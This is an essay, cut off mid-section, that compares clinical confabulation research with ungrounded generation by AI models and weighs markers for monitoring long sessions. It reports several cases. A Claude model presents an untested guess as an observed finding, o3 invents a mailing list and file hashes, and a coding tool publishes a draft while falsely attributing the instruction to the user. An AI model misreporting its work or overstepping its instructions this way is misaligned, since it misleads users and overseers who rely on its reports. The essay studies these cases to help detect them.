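# What clinical confabulation research implies for detecting ungrounded generation in long AI sessions

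## What do confabulation and ungrounded generation mean?

Confabulation is the sincere report of something false. Neurologists see it in some patients with brain damage. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm ruptured in an artery at the base of her brain. Despite all the evidence around her, she was convinced that she worked at the clinic, and she repeatedly left her own therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. She wasn't lying, and her belief drew on her real past work of seeing patients.

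Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes produce similar text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one case. A user and the model were looking for bugs in software that stores access credentials. The model opened a test session to check whether two credentials with the same name could get mixed up, but ran nothing in it. At turn 139, it nevertheless presented the mix-up as a finding and warned that one customer's requests might go through on another customer's credentials. Sixty turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof. The model checked the test session, found "zero events", and acknowledged that its wording implied an observation when "we never looked".

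Both speakers were fluent and specific, and neither showed any doubt. If the likeness is deep enough, it could help detect such inventions while a session is still running. A monitoring program could compute three candidate signals: how much the model has written relative to the material it has received, shifts in its register (the level and manner of its language), and resistance to correction. Testing these signals requires stable definitions, but the definitions conflict in both clinical and AI research.

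### The clinical term

An archived entry in the medical reference work StatPearls describes confabulation as "honest lying" and distinguishes two types. Provoked confabulation is a false memory produced in response to a question or memory test, as when a patient who cannot name the forty-fourth US president gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". Spontaneous confabulation is unprompted, as when a patient volunteers false information at the dinner table. Schnider uses "spontaneous" more strictly, for cases in which patients also act on the false idea, as the psychiatrist did. A young lawyer with an inflammation of the brain also did so when she searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her.

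*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) compares five published definitions. All five make falsity central, and four add that the patient is sincere or unaware. Only one requires the patient to hold the belief "in spite of clearly presented evidence to the contrary". Bernecker treats unavoidable resistance to evidence as a mark of delusion and says confabulation can exist without it. The choice of definition affects the third candidate signal, resistance to correction. If resistance is part of the definition, every confabulating patient resists correction by definition, and the signal looks perfect before anyone has examined a patient. The looser definition lets researchers test whether confabulating patients resist correction.

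### Sessions and what grounds them

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from the text before it. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. A session is one continuous conversation, or one continuous task that the model carries out with software tools, in which the model's earlier output becomes later input. Grounding input is the material in a session that can support a claim, such as documents, tool results and the user's statements. Ungrounded generation is output presented as fact without support from the grounding input or reliable knowledge, even if it happens to be true. "Fabrication" here means ungrounded generation of specific content and does not imply intent.

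Long sessions are a problem because the context window holds both the grounding input and the model's own earlier writing. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this works in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue shared goals over weeks. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to a memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it, and the next session starts from the condensed version. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts and reasoning that came with them, so an invented detail can return as a settled fact.

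AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI's model o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that had never existed. A second agent took this as an instruction and created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, while several people repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. According to AI Digest, which runs AI Village, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. By then the agents had a file name, search records and many messages about the list, but none of these was grounding input for the claim that the list existed, because they all came from the original invention.

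Text attributed to the user in a conversation may not have come from the user. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (dwyer.co.za, 2026), a programmer's post, describes asking the coding tool for the five worst typos in a draft. The tool listed them, then wrote that they were all intentional and that the draft should go live. It published the draft and afterwards insisted that the user had sent that message. The post doesn't establish whether the model or the software around it caused the error. Either way, a statement should count as the user's only if the user actually typed it, because the model's account of who wrote it can be wrong.

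### Grounded is different from true

The flaw that Claude reported at turn 139 may be real, but nobody had checked for it. If a later test found the flaw, the report would be correct but still a fabrication, because Claude had presented a guess as an observation.

Philosophers of memory call this kind of case veridical confabulation. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that the definition of confabulation should not require falsity, because the same confabulatory process can produce a true or a false result. His example is the "lost in the mall" experiment, in which researchers lead people to remember an event that they never experienced. If one participant, unknown to the researchers, really had experienced the event, the memory would arise in the same way and be accurate only by accident. He compares this to a hallucination that happens to match the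 scene in front of the person. Bernecker borrows the case of a patient who has no access to his own biography but, when asked his age, gives the right number by chance.

Michaelian and Bernecker disagree about what is missing in such cases. Michaelian thinks it is a reliable memory process. Bernecker objects that some genuine memories are poorly justified and some confabulations well justified. He holds that confabulation lacks the right causal history, because the apparent memory does not depend on the past experience as a real one would. Similarly, a model's sentence may agree with a document in the context window even though the model would have written the same sentence whatever the document had contained. The sentence is grounded if agreement with the evidence is enough, but not by a standard like Bernecker's. To apply that standard, someone would have to alter the document and run the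 model again. The definition of ungrounded generation given above uses the evidential standard, so claims can be checked by reading the session's material, but some that agree with it only by luck will count as grounded.

Research on tool calls applies the same idea. A tool call is a structured request through which a model makes other software act, with a parameter for each detail. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) give the example of a user who wants to fly from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027 but begins with "I want to fly to Sydney". At that point, only the destination has support. If the model asks for the departure city and the user answers "Melbourne", both cities have support but the date still has none. If the model then books a flight for 26 March, the date is correct, but Vijayvargiya and Lokesh still count it as a hallucination (the usual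 AI term for ungrounded output) because the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly.

The definition used here accepts reliable knowledge as support, so a model may fill in the code of an airport the user has named, but not a travel date the user never gave. *CONFETTI* (2025), another evaluation of tool calls in conversation, is stricter. Its grading instructions require every parameter value to appear explicitly in the conversation, so even an airport code counts as hallucinated if nobody has mentioned it. Some values are only partly grounded. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that when a user gave only "2 PM" and the software needed a full date and time, the model kept the time and invented the date. Their automatic labels for grounding agreed with human judgement 89 percent of the time, in a domain they chose because its boundaries are unusually clear.

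### Two opposite uses in AI research

AI researchers have also borrowed the word "confabulation" and given it conflicting meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, apply it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary. By arbitrary they mean that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices among likely words. When they asked a model several times what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Their definition excludes errors that the model repeats consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. This suits their detection method, which looks for disagreement in meaning between repeated answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum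 for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same way.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a confabulation as a confident wrong answer that persists. Kim and colleagues test for persistence by rephrasing the question, varying the instructions and changing the settings that control random choice. They call the original error a "semantic illusion" if any version produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. The sotorasib error therefore becomes a semantic illusion, because the model answers correctly on some attempts. The two definitions still overlap when a model gives a different wrong answer each time. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers.

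How often the newer label applies also depends heavily on the test. Kim and colleagues tested two small models on factual questions without giving them any documents. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36 percent of the errors were confabulations. When an added instruction allowed the models to say they did not know, the figure fell to 4 percent, and most of the difference moved into a separate category for expressed uncertainty. The broader word "hallucination" is not used much more consistently. Of the papers they audited with that word in the title, only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error.

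Both definitions require a wrong answer, so neither covers the correctly guessed travel date. Both also address whether the answer stays the same when someone repeats the question, which the clinical definitions mostly leave out. A result about "confabulation" in one of these papers may not apply to the other, let alone to patients. It is safer to use "confabulation" only for people and "ungrounded generation" for models.

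### Measuring a marker

A marker is any observable sign meant to identify the cases of interest. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. Most markers yield a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a case. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the marker scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

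None of these numbers gives the user of an alarm what he or she most needs, which is the chance that this particular alarm is right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the cases are. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's turns contain a fabrication, and that a marker has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Over 1,000 turns it performs like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
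|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated turns | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound turns | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All turns | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30 percent. When the marker raises no alarm, the turn is sound about 99 percent of the time, but this is less impressive than it seems because 95 percent of all turns were sound.

The problem remains even with a very good AUROC. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector for hallucinated tool calls reached 0.966 on one model. With the alarm threshold set so that 1 percent of calls without hallucinations triggered it, the detector caught 38.7 percent of the hallucinations. Applied to the thousand turns above, those rates would produce about 29 alarms, two thirds of them correct, and miss about 31 of the 50 fabrications.

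Real rates may be well below 5 percent. Among 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5, Anthropic counted 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and three in which it invented key details it had never observed. If the marker with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity judged each use once, about 28 percent of its alarms for the guesses would be correct. For the invented details, under 3 percent would be correct, or two or three real cases among about ninety alarms. Anthropic used Claude to find these problems, so the counts omit any that Claude missed. The counts are also per use, and a session can run to hundreds of turns, so the rate will usually be even lower for a marker that has to judge every turn.

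## What goes wrong when a patient confabulates?

A sign that identifies confabulating patients can help detect ungrounded generation in language models only if the mechanism that produces it in patients has a counterpart in models. Neurologists disagree about this mechanism, partly because they have used "confabulation" to mean several different things.

Moscovitch's *Confabulation* describes a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to both frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage. HW said that he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. He laughed and said, "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW answered that he and his wife had adopted them. The interviewer then told him that his record showed a marriage of over 30 years. HW found this very strange but still maintained that it was four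 months. A few questions later, he said that he had been married before and divorced, and that the first marriage was invalid because he was Catholic.

Moscovitch calls HW's answer of four months a primary confabulation, because HW was honestly answering a question. His claims about the adoption and the earlier marriage were secondary confabulations, which he produced to reconcile that answer with other things he knew or had just heard. Anyone who believed the first answer would need explanations of this kind, though few healthy people would accept the ones HW gave. It is harder to explain why he believed the first answer.

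### The kinds of confabulation

In *Confabulation* (1972), Berlyne complained that psychiatrists used the term widely but defined it poorly. Berlyne distinguished two types. In momentary confabulation, a person answers a question about the past with something false, often a real memory moved to the wrong time. In fantastic confabulation, the false memories arise unprompted. The person also behaves as though they were true, according to *'Confabulation' in narrative disclosure by Schizophrenic patients* (Kramer, Bryan and Frith, 1998). Kopelman later revised the terms to "provoked" and "spontaneous", which *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes as the most common terms today.

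Neither pair works well for the retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. Nobody had prompted her, but her belief was not fantastic. "Spontaneous" covers her case, but it also covers patients who volunteer wild stories and never act on them. Schnider therefore distinguishes four forms. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues looked for all four in 29 patients with amnesia (severe memory loss) and gave them two tests of reality filtering, Schnider's term for the ability to sense whether a memory concerns the present.

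| Form | What the patient does | What it went with in the 29 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in memory tests | Adds false words when recalling a list | No other form of confabulation and no particular mental weakness |
| Momentary | Gives a false account in conversation or in answer to a question | Poor mental flexibility, a tendency to fill gaps, and failure on one reality-filtering test |
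| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on the false idea and is confused about time, place or situation | Failure on both reality-filtering tests |
| Fantastic | Tells nonsensical or impossible stories | Seen in one patient, who had widespread mental impairment and failed the reality-filtering tests |

A patient can have one form of confabulation without another. One man added 20 false words to a list, where healthy people add about one, but he was well oriented and did not act on false ideas. Another man added no false words but did act on false ideas. The fantastic confabulator, a 34-year-old whose brain had gone without oxygen after his heart stopped, said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy. This evidence covers only a few patients and comes from the research group that proposed the four forms.

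Stories like the helicopter one are rare. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) puts bizarre or fantastic content at less than 5 percent of confabulations. Most of the rest is so ordinary that a listener who doesn't know the patient's life can't tell it from a true memory.

### Causes and damaged areas

Doctors first described confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome, a lasting memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers. Another common cause is a ruptured aneurysm (a weak bulge in a blood vessel) of the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the frontal lobes. Head injuries, brain inflammation and dementia can also cause it. According to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, confabulation is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects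 the front and sides of the brain.

Schnider argues that the location of the damage matters more than the disease. Leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, he says, every known patient with a limited injury who acted on false ideas in this way had damage either to the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex (on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes) or to an area directly connected to it. Yet Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 damaged areas across all kinds of confabulation.

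Both could be right if the areas belong to one circuit. *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* used a database of 1,000 brain scans to look up the connections of 25 injury sites from published cases. All 25 were connected to the mammillary bodies, two small structures deep in the brain that Korsakoff syndrome typically damages. They were also more strongly connected to the orbitofrontal cortex than the sites of injuries that cause amnesia.

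This method has since been criticized. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that the neuroscientist van den Heuvel noticed that the published networks for psychosis, addiction and depression looked similar, although each should be specific to its own condition. *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, by Cui, Zhu and colleagues, defends the method. The confabulation study is partly protected from the criticism because it compared its sites with 135 injuries that had caused other symptoms and found the mammillary link specific to confabulation. A single circuit therefore remains plausible, but damage to it is not enough on its own to cause confabulation. Schnider notes that only a minority of people with the typical injury confuse reality for long.

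### Searching memory and checking the result

Moscovitch thinks that patients like HW have lost control over how they search their memories. His theory, the strategic retrieval account, begins with two ways of remembering. Sometimes a specific cue, such as a familiar face, brings up a memory almost automatically. At other times remembering is more like solving a problem. A man who has to work out how long he has been married might go through these steps:

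1. He forms a search by deciding what the question requires, such as the year of his wedding.
2. He uses general knowledge and facts about his own life to find a more specific cue, perhaps the house he lived in then.
3. The cue brings up a memory.
4. He has a quick sense that the memory is, or isn't, what he was looking for. Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and colleagues added this "feeling of rightness" in later versions of the theory. It comes before any deliberate thought.
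5. He checks the memory deliberately against the purpose of the search and against other things he knows. If it doesn't fit, he searches again.

A poor search, a vague cue or damage to stored memories affects what a patient recalls, and so shapes the content of a confabulation, but doesn't necessarily cause one. Patients often give no answer, or one with little detail, and Moscovitch says such omissions are their most common error. A confabulation occurs only if the checks also fail to reject the wrong memory. HW could apparently still do part of the deliberate check, since he agreed that his story was "a little strange", but he didn't search again, possibly because four months still felt right to him.

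The later versions of the theory link the feeling of rightness to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region is on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes and overlaps with Schnider's orbitofrontal area. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* notes that patients' high confidence in their confabulations started a debate about what the region does.

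Confabulating patients often do no worse than other amnesic patients on standard tests of executive functions, the abilities used in planning, switching between tasks and holding back responses. Critics argue that if a failure of control caused confabulation, these tests should reveal it. Moscovitch replies that the tests mostly detect damage to the outer sides of the frontal lobes, while confabulation usually involves the lower inner part. This is anatomically reasonable, but it means that standard tests can't be evidence for a failure of control either.

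Dalla Barba and La Corte raise a more basic objection, that theories of this kind put a little person inside the frontal lobes who already knows which memories are true. Moscovitch's deliberate check doesn't need such a person, because it only compares a memory with the question and with other knowledge. It can detect a contradiction without direct access to the past, but it can also miss a false memory that happens to fit.

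### A filter for the present

Schnider instead asks why some patients confuse the past with the present, and is less concerned with why patients tell false stories. The psychiatrist's memories of her work were accurate, but she had no sense that they no longer applied. This is temporal context confusion, in which a person treats something from the past as part of the present.

Schnider bases his theory on a task in which people see the same pictures in two rounds and must pick out only those that repeat within the current round. In the second round, every picture looks familiar, even on its first appearance. Schnider and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of healthy people during a similar task. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture first appeared in the second round, the recordings lacked a negative voltage over the front of the head that all other pictures produced.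 Activity related to recognition came later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognizes what the memory is.

The filter relies on a signal from the orbitofrontal cortex that marks a memory as irrelevant to the present, and anything without that mark passes as current. If the signal fails, memories, plans and passing thoughts all seem to be about the present, and the patient feels no doubt. When one of them happens to suit the situation, the patient's behaviour looks normal. The patient may then store the thought as a real experience. Schnider reports that confabulating patients sometimes recall events they had only talked about as though they had lived through them, so one error can lead to another.

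Schnider suggests that the signal comes from an older ability called extinction, the ability to abandon an expectation when the expected result stops coming. In monkeys, damage to the matching part of the orbitofrontal cortex impairs extinction, and many cells there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine briefly go quiet instead, so too much dopamine should disturb the filter. Consistent with this, healthy people made more false identifications on a hard version of the picture task after taking L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

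Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 300 milliseconds. Schnider's theory doesn't require that, because the filter acts before the memory's content is clear and determines only whether the memory belongs to the present. Their stronger objection is that the experiments cover minutes, or an hour at most, while patients confuse the present with periods that ended years ago. Schnider can answer that performance on the task closely follows how confused patients are about time and place, and recovers when they do. This supports a connection, but the timing was measured in healthy people, so researchers have to infer from patients' mistakes what happens in their brains at 200 milliseconds.

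### Where a memory came from and when

HW once mistook Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after the two had been discussing a friend who sold insurance. The source monitoring theory, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed, fits this kind of error well. It holds that people have to work out where a memory came from, in particular whether they experienced an event or only imagined it, and that patients confabulate when they can no longer do this.

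The main evidence against the theory comes from Johnson's own group, which found that a confabulating patient was no worse at identifying sources than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. The group concluded that poor source monitoring may contribute to confabulation but cannot be the only cause. Schnider adds that source tests require slow, conscious judgement, whereas his filter would act earlier and probably has to work before anyone can judge a source correctly.

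Dalla Barba and La Corte attribute confabulation to a distortion of temporal consciousness rather than to any failed check. Temporal consciousness is the experience of remembering one's own past, being oriented in the present and foreseeing one's own future. Normally it gives a person access to single events, such as yesterday's walk along a particular canal. In their account, a confabulating patient can reach only strong, much-repeated memories, and so experiences a habit as a single event. When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome how her illness had begun, she said that she'd had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother had called the doctor. In an experiment by the same research group, confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, mistook items they had seen several times for items they had seen once.

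Moscovitch objects that confusion about time can't explain inventions, or false statements about general knowledge, which isn't tied to the patient's own past. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, AB, who confabulated about general facts as well as her own life, though her doctors thought an undiagnosed cancer had made the problem worse. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that inventions are rare and may result from additional damage to brain areas that handle meaning. They suggest that when no habit fits the situation, the brain may supply the most plausible explanation it can find. This may be right, but it adds a second mechanism to the theory, one that has little to do with time.

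Dalla Barba and La Corte place temporal consciousness in the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that people need to store new events. Their theory therefore predicts that a patient whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides will have amnesia but never confabulate. As support, they cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none with hippocampal damage, and 28 cases that the review did not include. Schnider denies that such damage prevents confabulation and points to patients who confabulated despite extensive damage, including one with limbic encephalitis, a brain inflammation. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that this disease doesn't destroy both sides completely. In one patient described by Nahum and colleagues, the inflammation was severe on the left but mild on the right. One well-documented case of confabulation despite total loss on both sides would refute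 the prediction.

### Do patients believe what they wish?

The oldest explanation is that patients invent things to cover embarrassing gaps in memory. Researchers can test this with questions that have no answer, such as "Who is princess Lolita?" Nahum and colleagues gave 15 such questions to seven of the patients who acted on their confabulations. Four invented no answers, and the other three invented at most four each. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, calls gap-filling theories outdated. That may be too strong for momentary confabulation, which was associated with a tendency to fill gaps in Nahum and colleagues' study.

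A newer version of the idea is that patients' memories favour what they would like to be true. Fotopoulou and colleagues proposed this after finding that confabulations tended to be pleasant. Alkathiri and colleagues found a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognized. Personality may also matter. Moscovitch cites Gainotti's observation that people with dementia were two or three times as likely to confabulate if they had long tended to deny or explain away illness and had a need for prestige.

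But some confabulations are unpleasant. One man in Nahum and colleagues' study believed he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who were both alive and regularly visited him in hospital. Most patients who act on false ideas are trying to get to work or keep a family obligation, which are habits and not obviously wishes.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material disturbs Schnider's filter. They recorded brain activity in 19 healthy people who did the two-round task with pleasant and neutral photographs. People were slightly slower and less accurate with the pleasant pictures, but the electrical sign of the filter was equally strong for both kinds of picture. This is evidence that pleasantness alone doesn't disrupt a working filter. It is much weaker evidence about patients,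 because their filter may be damaged and their wishes concern their own lives rather than photographs of landscapes and animals.

Supporters of the wish theory can accept all of this if they claim only that motives influence which false memory a patient produces. Schnider allows that motives may explain the content of false ideas, and possibly the patient's willingness to talk about them. On that view, a wish might explain why a patient believes he is late for a meeting rather than a medical appointment, but not why he believes he has to leave at all.

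### What the theories still dispute

Most researchers agree that the main problem is in retrieving memories, not in storing them. Moscovitch's best evidence is that patients also confabulate about events from long before their injury, which they stored when their brains were healthy. Researchers also widely agree that confabulations draw mostly on real experience, and that a false memory can seem as real to the patient as a true one.

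Moscovitch and Schnider disagree about what normally prevents the error. For Moscovitch it is a check on whether a memory answers the question, and for Schnider it is a signal that the memory doesn't concern the present. Both theories include a fast process that comes before deliberate thought, but brain recordings suggest that Moscovitch's feeling of rightness and Schnider's reality filter are different processes. When healthy people noticed that a picture only resembled one they had seen, a signal appeared at 200 to 300 milliseconds, the same time as the filter's signal but with the opposite electrical polarity. Gilboa and colleagues described confabulating patients who failed on both kinds of task, and Schnider accepts that both processes may contribute in some patients.

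He offers the filter as an explanation only for confabulations that arise from confusion about reality. Doctors report momentary confabulation more often than any other form, but only a fairly small share of the patients who produce it have a faulty filter.

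## Which clinical tests separate confabulating patients from other patients with poor memory?

Most patients who confabulate also have poor memory, and many have frontal lobe damage. A test on which they do worse than healthy people may only be detecting the poor memory or the damage. To find a sign of confabulation itself, researchers have to compare confabulating patients with patients who remember just as badly but don't confabulate. Confabulation is fairly rare, so the studies that do this are small.

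### Sixteen patients with severe amnesia

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) compared 16 patients at a rehabilitation unit in Bern. All had heard a list of words five times, and none could recall more than four of them after a delay. Six counted as spontaneous confabulators because staff had seen them act on a false idea. A patient who said he was going to give a speech to parliament qualified only if he also acted on it, for example by packing his suitcase for the trip. The other ten were the comparison group, although at least one of them also invented stories when questioned.

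Two women in the study are evidence against the view, held by several earlier researchers, that spontaneous confabulation is a more severe version of the provoked kind. On that view, patients who act on false ideas should also add the most false words when they recall a list. One woman, aged 58, had damage to the underside of her frontal lobes from a ruptured aneurysm. She walked out of a test session to watch her children play on the terrace, although they were all adults, and one morning she packed her suitcase, believing that her little boy hadn't been fed. Yet she added no false words when recalling the list, and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned one. The other woman, aged 42, had a brain injury from a car accident. She added 37 false words, most of them from other tests, some taken days before. But she was fully oriented, never confabulated in conversation and never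 acted on a false belief.

Across the whole group, false words barely distinguished confabulators from the other patients. More than four in the entire test is abnormal. Four of the six confabulators exceeded that threshold, but so did seven of the other ten patients, giving a sensitivity of 67 percent and a specificity of 30 percent. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. The statistic that Schnider and colleagues used converts directly into an AUROC of about 0.52.

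They also tested the idea that patients fill gaps in memory, using the 15 questions about invented people, places and words that Nahum and colleagues later reused. The five confabulators who took this test answered 3.2 of the questions on average, against 1.1 for the other patients and 0.8 for healthy people, but individual scores varied so much that these differences could easily be chance. Only two confabulators and one other patient answered more questions than any healthy person did, so a high score produced few false alarms but missed three of the five confabulators. Gap-filling clearly isn't necessary for confabulation, since two of the patients who acted on false ideas answered none of the questions, but a group of five is too small to rule out that it plays a part in some patients.

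The confabulators also stored new information about as well as the other patients. The researchers showed long series of pictures, meaningless designs and made-up words, and asked the patients to say when an item was repeated. On average, 20 other items separated the repetitions, too many to hold in short-term memory. The two groups scored about the same on all three versions, and some of the confabulators were within the normal range. These patients had stored what they had just seen, so a lack of stored information can't be what made them confabulate.

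Finally, the two groups did not differ on frontal lobe tests, in which patients had to produce as many words or designs as they could, or name the colour of ink while ignoring the word printed in it. Most patients in both groups failed several of these tests.

### A score for confusing then with now

One test did separate the groups, an early version of the two-round picture task on which Schnider based his theory. Each run had 120 showings of simple drawings, at two seconds each. Eight of the drawings came back five times each, so a patient could correctly report 40 repeats, or "hits". The other 80 showings were first appearances, and reporting one of those as a repeat was a false positive. A second run an hour later used the same drawings but repeated a different eight, and only repeats within that run counted.

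The score, which Schnider's group calls temporal context confusion, is the increase in false positives from the first run to the second, relative to hits:

Temporal context confusion = (FP₂ ÷ hits₂) − (FP₁ ÷ hits₁)

FP stands for false positives, and the subscripts give the run. Dividing by hits adjusts for patients who recognize little or who say "yes" whenever they are unsure. Subtracting the first run's result removes the errors a patient makes even without an earlier run to interfere.

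Suppose a patient has 36 hits and 4 false positives in the first run, then 32 hits and 20 false positives in the second. The score is 20/32 − 4/36, or about 0.51. Another patient with a worse memory has 25 hits and 10 false positives, then 25 hits and 14 false positives. He made more than twice as many errors in the first run, but his score is only 14/25 − 10/25, or 0.16. These scores are close to the averages in the later study of 29 patients, where Nahum and colleagues found a mean of 0.52 in those who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 in the rest. They give 0.3 as the dividing line in their group's earlier work.

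In 1996, all five confabulators who took the task scored higher than all ten comparison patients and all the healthy people (an AUROC of 1). The three patients whose confabulations seemed most severe had the highest scores, while a man who had only just qualified as a confabulator scored close to the comparison patients. A sixth confabulator was no longer available when the researchers devised the task, but she had failed a different test, in which she had to say which of two words she had learned first. Because there were so few patients, the 95 percent confidence intervals extend down to 48 percent for sensitivity (five out of five) and 69 percent for specificity (ten out of ten).

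The result held up fairly well in the 2012 study by the same research group, in which ten patients acted on their confabulations. The published statistics correspond to an AUROC of about 0.89 for the two-run task and about 0.65 for false words in list recall. A newer task did slightly better than the two-run task, at about 0.94. In this task, patients saw two faces and had to predict which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk usually stayed with one face, but occasionally it failed to appear, which meant it had switched to the other. After such a failure, the patients who acted on their confabulations chose the old face again 74 percent of the time, and the others 24 percent.

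The best marker was a questionnaire with 20 questions about matters such as the date, the name of the hospital and the reason for being there. It classified 27 of the 29 patients correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. This result is less informative than it looks, because Nahum and colleagues had included disorientation in their definition of the confabulating group, so the questionnaire partly measured what they had already used to sort the patients. The two-run and face tasks have less of this problem, since nobody used those scores to decide who was a confabulator.

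### More words, more false words

False words did not identify the confabulators in 1996, but patients added more of them if they could recall more correct words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) or produce more words in the fluency test (0.51). Schnider and colleagues had expected the reverse, so they added 12 more patients, and the correlation with fluency was still 0.56.

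Schnider and colleagues' explanation is that some patients with poor memory search it more broadly than others. A broad search finds more of the right words but also brings up more wrong ones. A good memory alone can't be the cause, because healthy people would then add the most false words. The researchers also noticed that some patients added false words only in their first few tests, while others started after several months. This looks more like a strategy for coping with a bad memory than a fixed symptom.

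The explanation is plausible, but the finding behind it is weakly supported. When Schnider's group re-examined the question in 2012, the correlations between false words and the same two abilities were both below 0.15. *Intrusions and provoked and spontaneous confabulations on memory tests in Korsakoff’s syndrome*, by Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues, also found no sign that false words measure confabulation. The researchers tested a different patient group, 51 people with Korsakoff's syndrome who all confabulated in daily life according to their caregivers. Because some patients say more than others, the researchers divided each patient's false words by the total number of items recalled. Even then, the correlation was only 0.17 with provoked confabulation in daily life and 0.15 with spontaneous confabulation, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

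Rensen and colleagues also found that patients with poorer memories produced more provoked confabulation in daily life (a correlation of −0.37 with memory scores). This is compatible with the 1996 finding that provoked confabulation increased as recall improved, because the two studies used the term for different measures. In 1996 it meant false words on a list, and in Rensen's study it meant a caregiver's rating of what a patient said when questioned. The two measures are almost unrelated, so one can increase with better memory while the other increases with worse memory.

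### Patients with the same damage

The ten comparison patients in Bern had the same degree of memory loss as the confabulators, but most had different injuries. Only two had damage to the underside of the frontal lobes from a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery. The rest had strokes elsewhere, head injuries, Korsakoff syndrome, another kind of aneurysm, or brain damage after a cardiac arrest. A high score on the two-run task might therefore indicate damage in a particular area, whether or not the patient confabulates.

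In 2006, Gilboa and colleagues made a comparison that could distinguish these possibilities. They studied four confabulating patients, eight patients who had had the same kind of aneurysm but did not confabulate, and 16 healthy people. Six of the eight comparison patients also scored high on the two-run task, so its specificity was 25 percent, compared with 100 percent in Bern. At most four of the ten patients with high scores were confabulators. If both studies used about the same cutoff score, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times.

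The task's specificity depends heavily on the comparison group. It looks excellent against healthy people in both studies, and it also does well against a mixed group of amnesic patients. It does poorly against non-confabulating patients with the same damage as the confabulators, the group a doctor most needs to tell apart from them.

According to Rensen and colleagues, Gilboa's group concluded that confusing past and present may be necessary for spontaneous confabulation but isn't enough to cause it. This fits the high scores of the six patients who did not confabulate. But the comparison patients are few here too, and the two comparison patients in Bern with the same kind of aneurysm both scored below every confabulator. The 2012 study also included several non-confabulating patients with this kind of aneurysm, and the task still separated the groups well. The damage evidently doesn't always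 raise the score, and eight patients are too few to show how often it does.

Anyone who tests a monitor on language models can make the same mistake. A signal that separates fabricated technical findings from greetings and short factual answers may only be detecting long technical writing. The equivalent of Gilboa's comparison patients would be long, fully grounded technical answers from the same model on the same subjects.

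### Details from the wrong story

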